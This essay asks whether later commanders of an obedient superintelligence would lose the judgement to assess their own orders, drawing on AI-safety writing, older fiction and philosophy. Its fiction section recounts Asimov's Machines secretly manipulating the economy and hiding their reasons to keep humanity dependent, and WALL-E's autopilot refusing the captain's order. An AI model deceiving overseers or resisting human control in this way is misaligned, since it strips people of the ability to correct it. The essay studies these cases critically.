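# Would the commanders of an obedient superintelligence lose the ability to judge their own orders?

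## The scenario and the argument

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Most of the literature on such systems is about whether people could control one, and a smaller part is about what would happen to those people if they did. Suppose a superintelligence permanently obeys its human commanders, tells them the truth, and does all the work of government, engineering and science. The first commanders grew up without it, so they had to learn something about how hospitals, power grids and courts work, but their successors never have to. The question is whether those successors could still tell a good order from a bad one.

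### An obedient superintelligence and its commanders

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers "general-purpose AI", which quickly learns to perform well at anything humans can do well. He imagines everyone having an entire organisation of software agents and robots at their disposal, able to build bridges, improve crop yields, run elections and teach children to read. A superintelligence would be more capable still, doing all this better than any human expert, so its commanders would have no practical need for one.

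The computer scientist Boaz Barak defines obedience more carefully in his 2025 essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience*. His definition has two conditions. The AI must follow its instructions in all situations, doing its best to honour their intent as well as their wording. People must also be able to question it or inspect its internal workings and get a precise and faithful account of its reasoning, actions, observations and choices, at whatever level of detail they want. Barak does not require the AI to love humanity, or to be incapable of causing harm when ordered to. He treats intelligence and obedience as independent, so a system of any intelligence could be maximally obedient.

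Barak expects better and better approximations to this ideal, without a guarantee of perfection, but the argument about commanders assumes perfection for as long as the machine runs. From here on, "the servant" means a superintelligence that meets Barak's conditions in full. This generous assumption rules out disasters in which a machine follows the wording of an order and defeats its intent. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and the wish took his food and his daughter. A servant that follows intent would have known that he did not mean to include them. The assumption does not rule out disasters caused by a commander who means exactly what he says and is mistaken, or by one who has not thought about the matter enough to mean anything in particular.

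A commander is a person whose orders the servant obeys, or a member of a body whose orders it obeys. This could be a monarch, a minister, a company director or, if the whole electorate gives orders by vote, any citizen. An order is any instruction to the servant, from repairing a bridge to carrying out a standing policy for a whole society. Standing policies stay in force after the people who gave them die, so fifth-generation commanders have to judge the first generation's orders as well as new ones.

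Orders also differ in latitude, which is how much of their content the servant fills in. If the order is to stop the floods in a river delta, the servant might build embankments, dam the river upstream or move the villages, and the commander may choose among these or leave the choice open. Embankments stop floods but also keep out the silt that floods deposit, without which a delta slowly sinks towards sea level. To judge an order is to tell, before or after the servant carries it out, whether it serves what the commander cares about and what else it will cause. Judging an order to build embankments therefore requires some understanding of their effect on silt, and a view on how much the state of the land in a century matters compared with dry houses next spring.

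### The five premises

The worry is that later commanders would lose this ability. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Judging an order takes some understanding of the matter it concerns.
2. The servant's advice cannot fully replace that understanding.
3. People who neither do nor study the work lose that understanding or never gain it.
4. The loss deepens from one generation of commanders to the next.
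5. No safeguard that commanders will in fact keep up prevents this.

If all five hold, later commanders cannot judge the orders they give, although the servant carries out every one.

The loss in premise (3) can happen in two ways. Deskilling is losing a skill because a machine now exercises it, and never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from the start. The first commanders face deskilling, while anyone born later faces never-skilling. Never-skilling is harder to notice in oneself, because a person who never knew any hydrology has no memory of having understood a river. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites early evidence of skill atrophy among people who use present-day AI agents and warns that some users may never build the foundational skills.

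Premise (4) relies on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn mainly by working beside someone who has it. Once the last hydrologist who could train an apprentice has died, the next generation has to start from books, which don't preserve this knowledge, or from the servant. Recovery may be very slow. In the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), human capability that has fallen close to zero takes far longer to recover than the period over which institutions plan.

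Premise (1) requires only "some" understanding, and premise (2) holds if the servant's advice leaves any gap. Both are easy to accept in that form, but even if all the premises are true, they support only the conclusion that later commanders judge worse than the first ones did. To show that later commanders cannot judge their orders, the argument also needs the understanding that an order requires to be the same understanding that disappears when people stop doing the work, and it may not be. Someone who could never design an embankment may still know that they don't want the delta to sink, and may ask the servant whether it will. Much of the dispute is over how well such questions would enable a commander who has never studied rivers to judge the order.

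Premise (5) is a prediction about people's habits. In the model in *The enrichment paradox*, a rule that people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their capability, so a safeguard need not mean giving up most of AI's help. But commanders would have to keep such a rule through generations in which nothing visibly goes wrong, and an obedient superintelligence would waive it if they asked.

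### Enfeeblement

The worry comes mainly from Russell, who uses the term "enfeeblement" for the general decline of human abilities and drive when machines meet every need. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) traces the idea to *Human Compatible* (2019), where Russell warns that people could lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

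In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell explained why he expects this. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and he thinks they did so because they had to. Societies also reward learning for its own sake, with grades and Nobel prizes, but he thinks those customs depend mostly on the need for competent people and might decay very rapidly once that need goes. He does not count on natural curiosity to replace that need, noting that children who grow up in the wild do not take up physics or poetry. This conjecture about motives is contestable, since plenty of people already learn things they have no use for. The host, Robert Wiblin, came closest to the argument about commanders when he asked how children who never expect to need a job would become sharp and informed enough to work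 out what they want AIs to do.

Russell thinks that solving the control problem would not end the danger. *If We Succeed* describes a possible race of "lotus eaters" whose machines manage their entire civilisation, as in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). Russell's preferred AI would aim to realise human preferences. Since people do not want to be feeble in the long run, he hopes it would sometimes decline to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. But he fears that people will find exertion tiring and build machines that are a little more helpful than that.

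Barak's servant is more helpful than that. It ties the shoelaces whenever someone tells it to, so only the people who would then have to do the work themselves can make it hold back. Premise (5) is therefore easier to defend for an obedient machine than for one of Russell's design.

Russell's remedy is cultural, an ethos of "autonomy, agency, and ability". Rousse accepts the danger but thinks Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. For Rousse it is the capacity to care, which consists of skills that need practice: being moved by a concern, putting it into words, committing to it under uncertainty, and coordinating with other people around it. If that is right, commanders could lose the ability to judge their orders even if they still understood the consequences. A commander might know that the delta will sink but have no view on whether it matters.

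*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a taxonomy of dangers from AI, also defines enfeeblement to include the loss of both practical skill and the ability to recognise when an AI system's recommendations are inappropriate. An honest and highly competent servant should rarely make bad recommendations, but its commander would still have to recognise their own bad orders, which is harder.

### Disempowerment, guardianship and "perfect AI"

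*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds to the worry. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has more reason to educate them and listen to them than one funded by oil. If AI systems do the work, that reason fades and deliberate steering weakens too, even while each AI system follows its own specification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible end state in which people are still numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation.

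The commanders of an obedient superintelligence keep their influence, but the quality of their orders falls. If they order the delta drained, the superintelligence drains it. More control would help the displaced citizens whom Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it would not help commanders who cannot judge their orders, because they already have full control. People outside the commanding body could still lose all influence in the way that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, as a king's subjects might while the king keeps his.

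The distinction between incompetent and disempowered commanders is less clear when they give the AI a great deal of latitude. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ostensibly decide, but who rely on AI systems for which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Commanders who delegate that much keep the power to countermand the AI and little else, so which term fits them is partly a question of words.

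*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) is closer to the commanders' case because it also sets misalignment aside. In Krook's scenario, AI acts in humanity's best interests, but people still decline. He expects them to hand over decisions as AI gets smarter, until it becomes illogical to decide anything for themselves because the result would be worse. He expects institutions to start resisting human decisions at that point too. He compares this to conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control of a person's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, with her father in control of her money, work and daily schedule. Krook argues that under an AI guardian, people's critical thinking and decision-making would waste away from disuse and might take a long time to relearn.

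A commander's position reverses this analogy, because the guardian takes orders from the ward. This position is less humiliating than the one Krook describes but possibly more dangerous, because his guardian would at least overrule a foolish choice. Krook also assumes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, which would leave people in his scenario worse off even if their lives went better by every other measure. The argument about commanders does not need that assumption, because it depends on whether the orders get worse.

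The closest parallel is in education. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines a "perfect AI" that flawlessly executes any task once someone has specified the goal, but has no authority over which goals should govern. Yao argues that people would still need to learn the capacities for governing delegated work, including how to set and revise ends, ask for reasons and test them, and refuse an arrangement that has become harmful. Yao calls the erosion of these capacities "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from deskilling. A person can give up a routine calculation without losing any meaningful agency, while people who rely on specialists may forget how to question the results even if the specialists keep their skills.

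Yao argues that delegation reinforces itself, because each success can remove another chance to learn how to govern delegation. Meanwhile, output improves, so nobody sees a reason to stop. This seems a more promising way to support premise (3) than the loss of technical skill alone, since a commander needs to be able to question a plan for an embankment more than to design one. But the argument is conceptual, and Yao expressly does not claim to have measured any loss of learning.

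### Why bad orders would matter more

Subordinates have often limited the harm done by their rulers' bad orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials apply the law with discretion, that soldiers and police can refuse a command, and that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak is optimistic about building obedient AI, but he counts the loss of this check among the dangers of succeeding. His examples are Mark Felt, the FBI official who leaked to the press during Watergate, Edward Snowden, who exposed surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. Barak does not expect governments to willingly deploy an AI that would act as these men did. An honest, obedient AI could still tell its commander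 that an order was a mistake, but it would then carry the order out.

A toy calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this interacts with the competence of the commander. Say that a good order does 1 unit of good if someone carries it out in full, and a bad order does 5 units of harm. Human staff carry out 80% of good orders but only 30% of bad ones, because they drag their feet when an order looks foolish to them. The servant carries out everything. If *p* is the share of orders that are bad, the average result per order is:

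- with human staff, 0.8(1 − *p*) − 0.3 × 5*p* = 0.8 − 2.3*p*
- with the servant, (1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 1 − 6*p*

The servant gives the better result when fewer than about 5.4% of orders are bad. At 10%, the human staff are ahead by 0.57 to 0.40. The servant does net harm above roughly 17%, and the human staff only above about 35%. Different figures would move these thresholds, but as long as human staff resist bad orders more than good ones, perfect execution gives better results only if the commander gives few enough bad orders. The calculation also leaves out scale. A superintelligence could apply an order to a whole society at once, whereas a human administration might have tried it in a single province and heard complaints.

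For many orders, the servant could undo a mistake as efficiently as it made it. This is a reasonable reply to the argument, and it would be a real advantage over human governments, which tend to reverse themselves slowly. But someone has to recognise the mistake first, which again takes judgement, and some results, such as deaths, cannot be undone.

Barak suggests that governments require their AI systems to obey the constitution and other laws before any official's instructions, and that they keep humans in the loop for high-stakes decisions while making sure these people do not become "rubber stamps". Putting the law first would stop some bad orders from a minister, but it would do less about bad laws if the commanders also write them. A human in the loop can refuse a foolish order only if they recognise it as foolish.

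## Stories of people who no longer understand their machines

Long before anyone studied AI safety, fiction writers imagined people who had forgotten how their machines worked. Their stories can serve as thought experiments, in which a machine meets every need for centuries and the author works out how people might then live. To learn from them, a reader has to know exactly what the characters have lost, and most of the stories don't distinguish between three different losses.

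People may lose the ability to repair the machine or build another, the ability to live without it, or the judgement to know what to ask of it. Losing one does not always mean losing the others. Most drivers could not rebuild a gearbox, and many would struggle to get to work without a car, but they know where they want to go. A mechanic who can repair the car may still choose the wrong destination.

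Losing the ability to repair a machine, or to live without it, does little practical harm until the machine breaks. The superintelligence would maintain itself and never fail, so its commanders could live with both losses indefinitely. Losing the ability to judge their own orders would do harm even while the machine worked perfectly. A useful question about each story is therefore whether anything would still go wrong if the machine never failed. The losses may well share a cause, since someone who could mend a dam probably also knows what it does to the river, but a story about a broken machine is at best indirect evidence about bad orders.

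### *The Machine Stops*

In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity lives underground in identical hexagonal rooms, one person to each. Buttons on the walls bring food, a bath, a bed, music or a conversation with a friend. The main character, Vashti, gives ten-minute lectures on the history of Australian music without leaving her armchair. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, wants to see the stars from the surface of the earth.

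In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti knows how to use the Machine but has no idea how it works. Her only book, published by the Central Committee, tells her which button to press in any contingency. The "master brains" who understood the whole Machine died long ago. They left full directions, which their successors divided among themselves, and the better each person learned their own portion, the less they understood of anybody else's. In the end, Forster writes, there was "not one who understood the monster as a whole". The directions survived, but apparently they could not pass on an understanding of how the parts fitted together.

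The Central Committee is nominally in charge. It decides whether Kuno may become a father, and it threatens him with "Homelessness", which means death by exposure to the surface air. But Forster compares its role in the great changes of the age to that of kings who announced wars without causing them. The Committee gives way to pressures whose source nobody knows.

One such change is the abolition of respirators, without which nobody can visit the surface. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer get at their subject matter, but then find that audiences like a lecture on the sea just as much when it is assembled from earlier ones. A celebrated speaker warns his audience against first-hand ideas and tells them to learn about the French Revolution from what one commentator thought another commentator thought about it. They applaud him, having just given up their last means of checking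 anything for themselves.

The Machine maintains itself through the Mending Apparatus. When Kuno escapes up an old ventilation shaft, the Apparatus closes the gap behind him and sends out long white tubes, like worms, that drag him back down. Some years later, Vashti notices gasping sounds in her music. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix the fault shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it takes complaints only through the Committee she is complaining about. When she asks whether others have complained, that Committee refuses to answer.

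She stops minding the gasps and comes to hear them as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and the poetry machine's bad rhymes, but not to going without sleep, so there is an outcry when beds fail to appear all over the world one day. The Committee confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and this frankness calms everyone. The celebrated speaker proposes that they wait patiently for the Apparatus to recover.

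By this time it is too late to learn. The air turns foul and the light dims. The people of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station works, though it is in France. Then the communication system fails, and the hum that everyone has heard since birth stops. The silence alone kills thousands. Vashti presses button after button, and dies in the dark beside her son.

Only a breakdown exposes what Forster's people have lost. If the Mending Apparatus had kept working, nobody would have had to repair the Machine or breathe the outer air, and Vashti would have lived out her life believing that she was growing more spiritual. The division of knowledge also threatens commanders less than it seems to. Forster's people have nobody to ask about how the whole Machine works, because no person understands it and the Machine does not explain itself. An obedient superintelligence would understand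 the whole system and could explain it, and it would have told Vashti how many others had complained.

Some of the details do not depend on the breakdown. A fleet of working air-ships crosses the world on a fixed timetable and arrives empty, because keeping the service up is easier than stopping it. The service made sense when people travelled, and nobody has revised it since. When somebody suggests abolishing it, the air-ships have "somehow worked themselves into the Machine's system" and they stay. This is a small case of a standing order that has outlived its purpose, and a perfectly reliable machine would still have carried it out.

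Vashti's adjustment to the gasps is more worrying, because people could adjust in the same way to the results of a bad order that the servant had carried out perfectly. She loses the standard she would need to notice that anything was wrong. Commanders who grew up in a sinking delta might likewise take salt in the fields for granted and never ask whether the land had once been higher, even though an honest servant would tell them.

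### The Eloi

The Eloi in Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895) are more like commanders than Vashti is, because they were once masters. A Victorian inventor, the Time Traveller, meets them in the year 802,701. They are small, pretty and friendly, spend their time eating fruit, dancing and singing, and have forgotten how to make fire. The Morlocks live below ground, where they tend machinery and apparently make the Eloi's clothes. The Traveller concludes that the Eloi descend from a leisured class and the Morlocks from the workers who served it. He says the Eloi, like the Carolingian kings, "had decayed to a mere beautiful futility". The Eloi's weakness shows because the Morlocks have run short of other meat and have started eating them.

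His explanation is that intelligence exists only where change, danger and trouble require it. Comfort removed these above ground. The Morlocks kept rather more initiative, because machinery, "however perfect, still needs some little thought outside habit". According to this theory, ability stays with whoever does the work. If an obedient superintelligence did all of it, there would be no human workforce left to keep any ability.

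Wells's plot therefore depends on a revolt and Forster's on a breakdown, and the scenario excludes both. We also learn little about bad orders from the Eloi, who no longer give orders. The Traveller gets close to this point when he asks himself why, if the Eloi are the masters, they cannot make the Morlocks return his time machine. Whether they can get an order carried out is a fair test of who is in command, and the commanders of an obedient superintelligence, unlike the Eloi, would pass it however little they understood.

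### Machines that go on working

In *Twilight* (Campbell, 1934), people stop understanding their machines without any breakdown or revolt. A scientist from the year 3059 is stranded seven million years in the future, among cities that run flawlessly. Some have been empty for perhaps 300,000 years and keep running because nobody ordered them to stop. The machines still respond when he presses a button. The remaining people are gentle and have far better brains than his, and one of them does quintuple integrals in his head when asked. But all they know about the machines is that a certain lever has a certain effect. They cannot read, and their language has changed so much that they cannot understand their ancestors' recordings. They once had machines that could think, but somebody switched these off and nobody knows how to start them again.

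According to the visitor, they have lost their curiosity. They wonder at the stars and the machines but do nothing about it. The loss is visible only by comparison with the visitor, not through any disaster. The visitor learns more in six months than they have in two or three thousand years of life.

This is the closest of the older stories to the scenario, and it suggests a form of lost judgement that is easy to overlook. Campbell's people give hardly any orders, rather than foolish ones, because it does not occur to them that things could be different, and so their machines go on maintaining parks for the dead. An important difference from the commanders is that these people have no adviser, because the thinking machines are off. An obedient superintelligence would advise as well as obey, but that would help only people who wanted to ask it something. The visitor's remedy is to restart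 five of the thinking machines and order them to build a curious machine. This would restore curiosity to the world, though not necessarily to the people.

*Twilight* also describes a ruinous decision made long before the time of the incurious people at the end. Humanity wiped out disease, then insects and predators, then weeds, then the deer and rabbits that attacked its crops, and finally the microscopic life in the air and water. Small fish had lived on the creatures that fed on microbes, and big fish on small ones, so the sea died within a generation. In Campbell's chronology, human knowledge was still growing at that point and had millions of years of progress ahead of it, so the people who killed the sea understood their machines. If that is plausible, competent early commanders could also leave their successors a badly damaged world, and the decline of later generations would be only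 part of the problem.

Isaac Asimov wrote two stories in which leaders rely on computers that work. In the later one, *The Feeling of Power* (1958), Earth is fighting a war in which each side's computers cancel out the other's missiles. Computers have long designed other computers, and nobody can multiply without one. Myron Aub, a lowly technician, has rediscovered arithmetic by studying ancient machines, and he multiplies 17 by 23 on paper in front of a general and a congressman. The congressman checks the result on his pocket computer and asks how Aub knows that seven times three is twenty-one. Aub replies that the computer always gives that answer. The congressman points out that it might not always do so, and Aub has no reply.

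All these men have true beliefs about multiplication but don't understand why those beliefs are true. They can check a computer only by using another one. When the president hears of the discovery, he wonders how anyone could know how a computer works.

The government sets up a secret project, and the general who runs it admits that he does not understand the methods. He wants ships without computers, which would cost a tenth as much, and missiles steered by a man inside doing arithmetic, because he considers a man more dispensable than a computer. Aub kills himself. So the leaders recover a lost skill, though only through other people, and immediately give a terrible order. The computers are not to blame for all of this. Commanders who could multiply have also treated soldiers as expendable, and Asimov gives no reason to think that being able to do arithmetic by hand would have made this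 general kinder.

The general's ignorance may also matter for a more mundane reason, which is that he overlooks speed. Earlier, Aub took so long to multiply two four-digit numbers that the general got out his watch. The general now proposes using men who calculate this way to outfly computer-guided missiles. Someone who understood the calculations would have asked how many of them a missile needs per second. Here the machines work, the commander's order is probably foolish even by his own standards, and none of the scientists he addresses objects. That illustrates the worry about commanders better than anything in the collapse of Forster's Machine, although Asimov's computers only calculate, whereas an honest adviser would have raised the problem of speed at once.

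The computers in Asimov's earlier story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) do give advice. There are four, called the Machines, and each manages the economy of a quarter of the world in 2052. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, learns of small inefficiencies that should not occur. He cannot check the Machines' work, so he consults the officials who run the four regions. He decides that a movement hostile to the Machines is disobeying their instructions, and he proposes to suppress it. The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that he is wrong and that the Machines are causing the inefficiencies on purpose. They do it to slightly harm the movement's members, because they have concluded that humanity needs them to stay in control.

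Byerley holds the highest office on Earth and comes close to suppressing a political movement because of a false diagnosis, while the Machines are running as they intend. His error depends on the Machines' secrecy, so it is not a pure case of lost judgement. The Machines hide their reasons to avoid provoking anger and resistance. An honest servant would have told Byerley the truth when he first asked, though he might not have been able to assess the answer. Calvin suggests that the arrangement may be for the best, since human beings were always at the mercy of economic forces they did not control. Byerley is horrified at first, and has no independent way to find out if she is right.

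Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008) is the most hopeful of the six works. Humans have lived for some seven hundred years aboard a starship where robots do everything, and they have grown too heavy and idle to walk. The captain has almost nothing to do. When robots bring back a living plant from the ruined Earth, he asks the ship's computer what Earth is, and its answers lead him to ask about the sea, farming and dancing late into the night. He decides to take everyone home. The autopilot refuses, because the head of the company that built the ship secretly ordered it never to return. The captain has to get to his feet and wrestle the autopilot for the controls.

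This captain cannot repair the ship, and at the start he would not survive a week off it. He still regains enough judgement to give one very important order, by asking simple questions of a machine that answers them truthfully. If real commanders could do the same, lost judgement would be much easier to recover than lost engineering skill. But the film makes this look easy, and he starts asking only because a plant happens to turn up. The autopilot is still following a dead man's order that was reasonable when Earth was uninhabitable. Commanders of an obedient superintelligence could cancel such an order without a fight, once they found out that it existed and that the reason for it had gone.

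### What stories can show

Many of these plots need a breakdown, a revolt or a secret because a decline that nothing reveals makes a poor story. If a ruler gives slightly worse orders than his father did, and a machine carries them out in full, nothing happens to expose the difference. Even the stories in which the machine keeps running have to bring in something from outside, such as Campbell's time traveller or the plant in *WALL-E*. They do this partly because the audience needs a comparison, but the characters need one too. It is not obvious where commanders would get theirs if everybody alive had grown up under the same machine.

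Fiction can show that a situation is conceivable and suggest mechanisms for researchers to look for. Forster offers at least two good ones, in the empty air-ships and the gasps that turn into melody. But fiction can't show that any of this is likely, because the author decides what happens. The six stories also shouldn't be counted as six observations. Forster wrote his partly to rebut one of Wells's utopias, and a story in which people stayed curious and gave sensible orders for a thousand years would be hard to publish. Wells uses his own narrator to warn against drawing conclusions too fast. The Traveller later calls his first theory about the Eloi plausible enough, "as most wrong theories are!" He had explained their whole history as a conquest of nature on his first evening among them, before he knew that the Morlocks existed.

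The timescales are the least informative part of these stories, because each writer simply picked one. The Eloi decline over thousands of generations, which gives heredity time to work, and Campbell allows seven million years. Even in *WALL-E* the decline takes seven centuries. The argument about commanders would be far more urgent if the loss took three or four generations, but the stories are not evidence of how long it would take.

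## What a commander has to understand to judge an order

Asimov's general could not multiply, and he never thought to ask how many multiplications a missile needs each second. Arithmetic lessons would not necessarily have taught him to ask. Premise (1) is unclear about which of these kinds of understanding a commander needs. The argument is much weaker if an attentive person can learn enough without ever doing an engineer's work.

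### Five abilities in one order

Competence in a matter like electricity supply includes at least five abilities:

1. doing the work
2. specifying what one wants
3. foreseeing side effects
4. checking the result
5. weighing the ends, which means deciding how much each thing at stake matters compared with the others

Suppose a commander orders the servant to give the continent cheap electricity within ten years. The servant has to design power stations, find sites for them, and balance supply and demand from second to second. It does all of this better than any human team could, so the work will go just as well if the commander knows nothing about power stations.

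Specifying the order is harder than it looks, because "cheap" can mean several things. One plan might supply nine-tenths of the population at 2 cents a unit and the rest, who live in the mountains and on islands, at 12 cents. Another might supply everybody at 4 cents. The average price is lower under the unequal plan, at 3 cents, but the islanders pay three times as much. Either plan could count as cheap. "Reliable" is just as hard to specify, since a supply that works for 99% of the hours in a year still leaves people without power for nearly 88 hours. Bills can also fall because taxpayers cover the difference, so the order doesn't settle who pays.

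A commander also has to understand an order's side effects. Dams flood valleys, solar farms take up fields, and coal towns lose jobs. Some effects occur only because the order succeeds. Cheap electricity makes it cheap to pump groundwater, and in parts of India heavily subsidised power for farmers' pumps has helped drain aquifers. Foreseeing that takes some knowledge of farming, which a commander thinking about electricity might not realise was relevant.

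Anyone can check the price by reading a bill, but risk is harder to check. If the servant builds nuclear reactors, the chance of a severe accident somewhere on the continent might be 1 in 10,000 a year, or it might be 1 in 1,000. The probability of ten years without an accident is 99.9% in the first case and 99.0% in the second, so ten quiet years are almost no evidence about which system the continent has, even though one is ten times as dangerous. An honest servant would give the right figure if asked, but the commander could not confirm it by watching.

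Even with all the facts, a commander still has to weigh the ends. They have to decide whether moving half as many people out of their valleys is worth the two more years of high prices that a twelve-year programme would bring, and whether people alive now should pay more for power so that their grandchildren have no old reactors to dismantle. Engineers can explain what each choice would involve, but they can't work out from engineering how much a village matters.

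In the scenario, the commander does none of the work but has the final say on goals, because a servant that decided what mattered would be ruling. An order can specify the details or leave them to the servant. The servant can predict side effects and check results far better than any person, but the commander still has to understand its reports and decide whether to change the order. How far the servant's explanations could make up for a commander's ignorance is a separate question.

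People who supervise present-day AI agents face a similar division of labour. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a research-group leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved each one, she might as well not have a secretary. They propose that she first set out rules, values and the conditions under which the agent should refer matters back to her, then inspect what it did and revise her instructions. Their proposal draws on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the outcome.

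Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. A servant that meets Barak's conditions would always comply and seldom mistranslate what its commander meant. Most remaining failures would be the commander's, in specifying the task or inspecting the result. The arrangement also relies on the supervisor to learn from each round, which she can do only if she can tell what went wrong.

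None of this requires the commander to know how to design a reactor. But people may learn to specify, foresee and check mainly by doing the work, in which case a commander who never did any would lack those abilities too. Philosophers have long disagreed about this.

### Aristotle, Plato and Hegel on masters and users

Aristotle, in the *Politics*, takes the view most favourable to the commanders. He writes that a master need only know how to order what the slave must know how to do, and that this knowledge is "not anything great or wonderful". Masters who can afford it leave even the ordering to a steward and spend their time on philosophy or politics. Earlier, he imagines tools that work by themselves, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", and says masters who had them would not need slaves. An obedient superintelligence would serve as both the steward and the tools. Aristotle is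 defending slavery in these chapters, which is indefensible, but whether he is right about how little a master needs to know is a separate question.

Aristotle may be right about households. A master who orders dinner finds out that evening whether the order was a good one. But Aristotle opens the *Politics* by rejecting the idea that a statesman is just a master with more people under him, so he doesn't support the view that governing a continent takes equally little knowledge. The masters in his example leave the household to a steward and use their leisure for politics, where they still deliberate about public affairs themselves. A commander who left that deliberation to the steward as well would go further than Aristotle does.

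Plato also thinks that people can judge work they cannot do, but he says more about how. In the *Republic*, he says that the horseman knows what makes a good bridle because he uses it. Even the smith and the leather-worker who make the bridle do not know this, and a painter can paint one without knowing anything about it. Similarly, a flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes play well and orders the kind he wants, and the maker obeys. The player has knowledge from experience, while the maker has only correct belief, which he gets by listening to the player.

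This is encouraging for commanders, since the flute-player need not be able to make a flute, but he does have to be able to play one. He has practised for years, and a bad flute frustrates him in ways a listener might not notice. Paul Shorey's notes to his translation cite a contrary remark by Coleridge, that a groom knows more about horses than his master does. Plato and Coleridge may both be right, about different masters. A master who rides every day soon finds out that a bit is hurting the horse's mouth, but one who only travels by carriage may never learn it. Commanders could easily end up like the carriage passenger. They could also end up like Plato's painter, able to describe a power grid fluently from the servant's summaries without any sense of what makes a good one.

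Large orders are also harder to judge because the commander is only one of the people who use the result. The commander pays an electricity bill like everyone else, but the people in the flooded valley find out what the dam is like to live with. By Plato's reasoning, they know things about the order that the commander does not. The commander would learn these things only by asking the residents or having the servant ask them.

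The *Cratylus* offers a model that suits rulers better. Plato again has users judge makers, as when the weaver judges the carpenter's shuttle and the steersman supervises the making of the rudder. He then says that the person who knows how to ask and answer questions should judge a lawgiver's work. The lawgiver in this dialogue gives things their names, which is far from setting energy policy, but a standing policy is still more like a law than like a flute. Yao thinks that even under a perfect AI, people would still need to be able to ask for reasons and test them, which is much the same skill as the questioning Plato describes. People could acquire it without building a reactor, though they would presumably have to practise on something.

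Hegel's *Master and Servant*, a passage from *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), is the least favourable to commanders. Two people fight for recognition, and the one who gives in to the fear of death becomes the other's servant. The master then gets the things he wants through the servant, who has to deal with their resistance while the master simply enjoys them. The master's satisfaction is fleeting, but the servant gives a lasting shape to something outside himself, and through this work he discovers that he has a "mind of his own".

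Hegel is writing about self-awareness here, so his argument does not imply that only workers understand the world, or that a commander would misjudge a dam. He does not claim that the servant becomes a good engineer, and he thinks that work without the experience of absolute fear gives a person only a vain and futile kind of independence.

His picture of the master is still useful, though one has to extend it beyond what he wrote. Someone who builds a dam meets resistance from the river, the budget and the villagers, and so learns that a person cannot have everything at once. The master never meets this resistance. A commander whose every order succeeds might likewise get little practice in giving up one thing for another. That would affect the ability to weigh ends, which is the only ability the scenario leaves entirely to the commander.

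### One expert and no rival

A master who leaves everything to a steward also needs some reason to think that the steward is competent. Plato raised this problem too, when he had Socrates wonder whether a layman could tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can rationally choose between two experts who disagree, as a juror must. He lists five kinds of evidence:

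- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who are qualified to rate experts, including degrees and licences
- evidence about the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

The commander has only one expert, which removes much of the evidence a novice could use to judge expertise. Goldman doubts that novices can often assess an expert's argument directly, because much of it is "esoteric", meaning that only specialists can tell whether it is true. But a novice can see that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, and can take this as a sign of greater expertise. No human could hold up the other side of such a debate against a superintelligence. The commander could order the servant to argue both sides, which might raise considerations the commander had missed, but this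 couldn't reveal a better expert because the same expert would be arguing each side.

Asking more copies of the servant would not help either. Suppose that expert X believes some hypothesis *H*. According to Bayes' rule, the strength of this evidence for *H* depends on the ratio

P(X believes *H* | *H* is true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply that ratio by

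P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) / P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false).

When Y copies whatever X believes, both of the probabilities for Y are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose X is nine times as likely to believe *H* if it is true as if it is false. If an independent second expert of the same quality also believed *H*, the combined ratio would rise from 9 to 81, but a thousand copies of X would leave it at 9. Goldman illustrates this with a guru and his slavish followers, and it applies equally to a thousand identical AI systems, however intelligent they are.

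Appraisals by qualified people would disappear more slowly. The first commanders could have human scientists test the servant while such scientists still existed. Their successors would rely on those results, as a patient relies on a doctor's diploma, but would have nobody able to repeat the tests.

The commander has less reason to worry about an adviser's interests and biases than any of Goldman's novices do. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The commander has this advantage only because the scenario assumes that the servant has no interests of its own, but such a servant's advice would be a large improvement on what rulers usually get.

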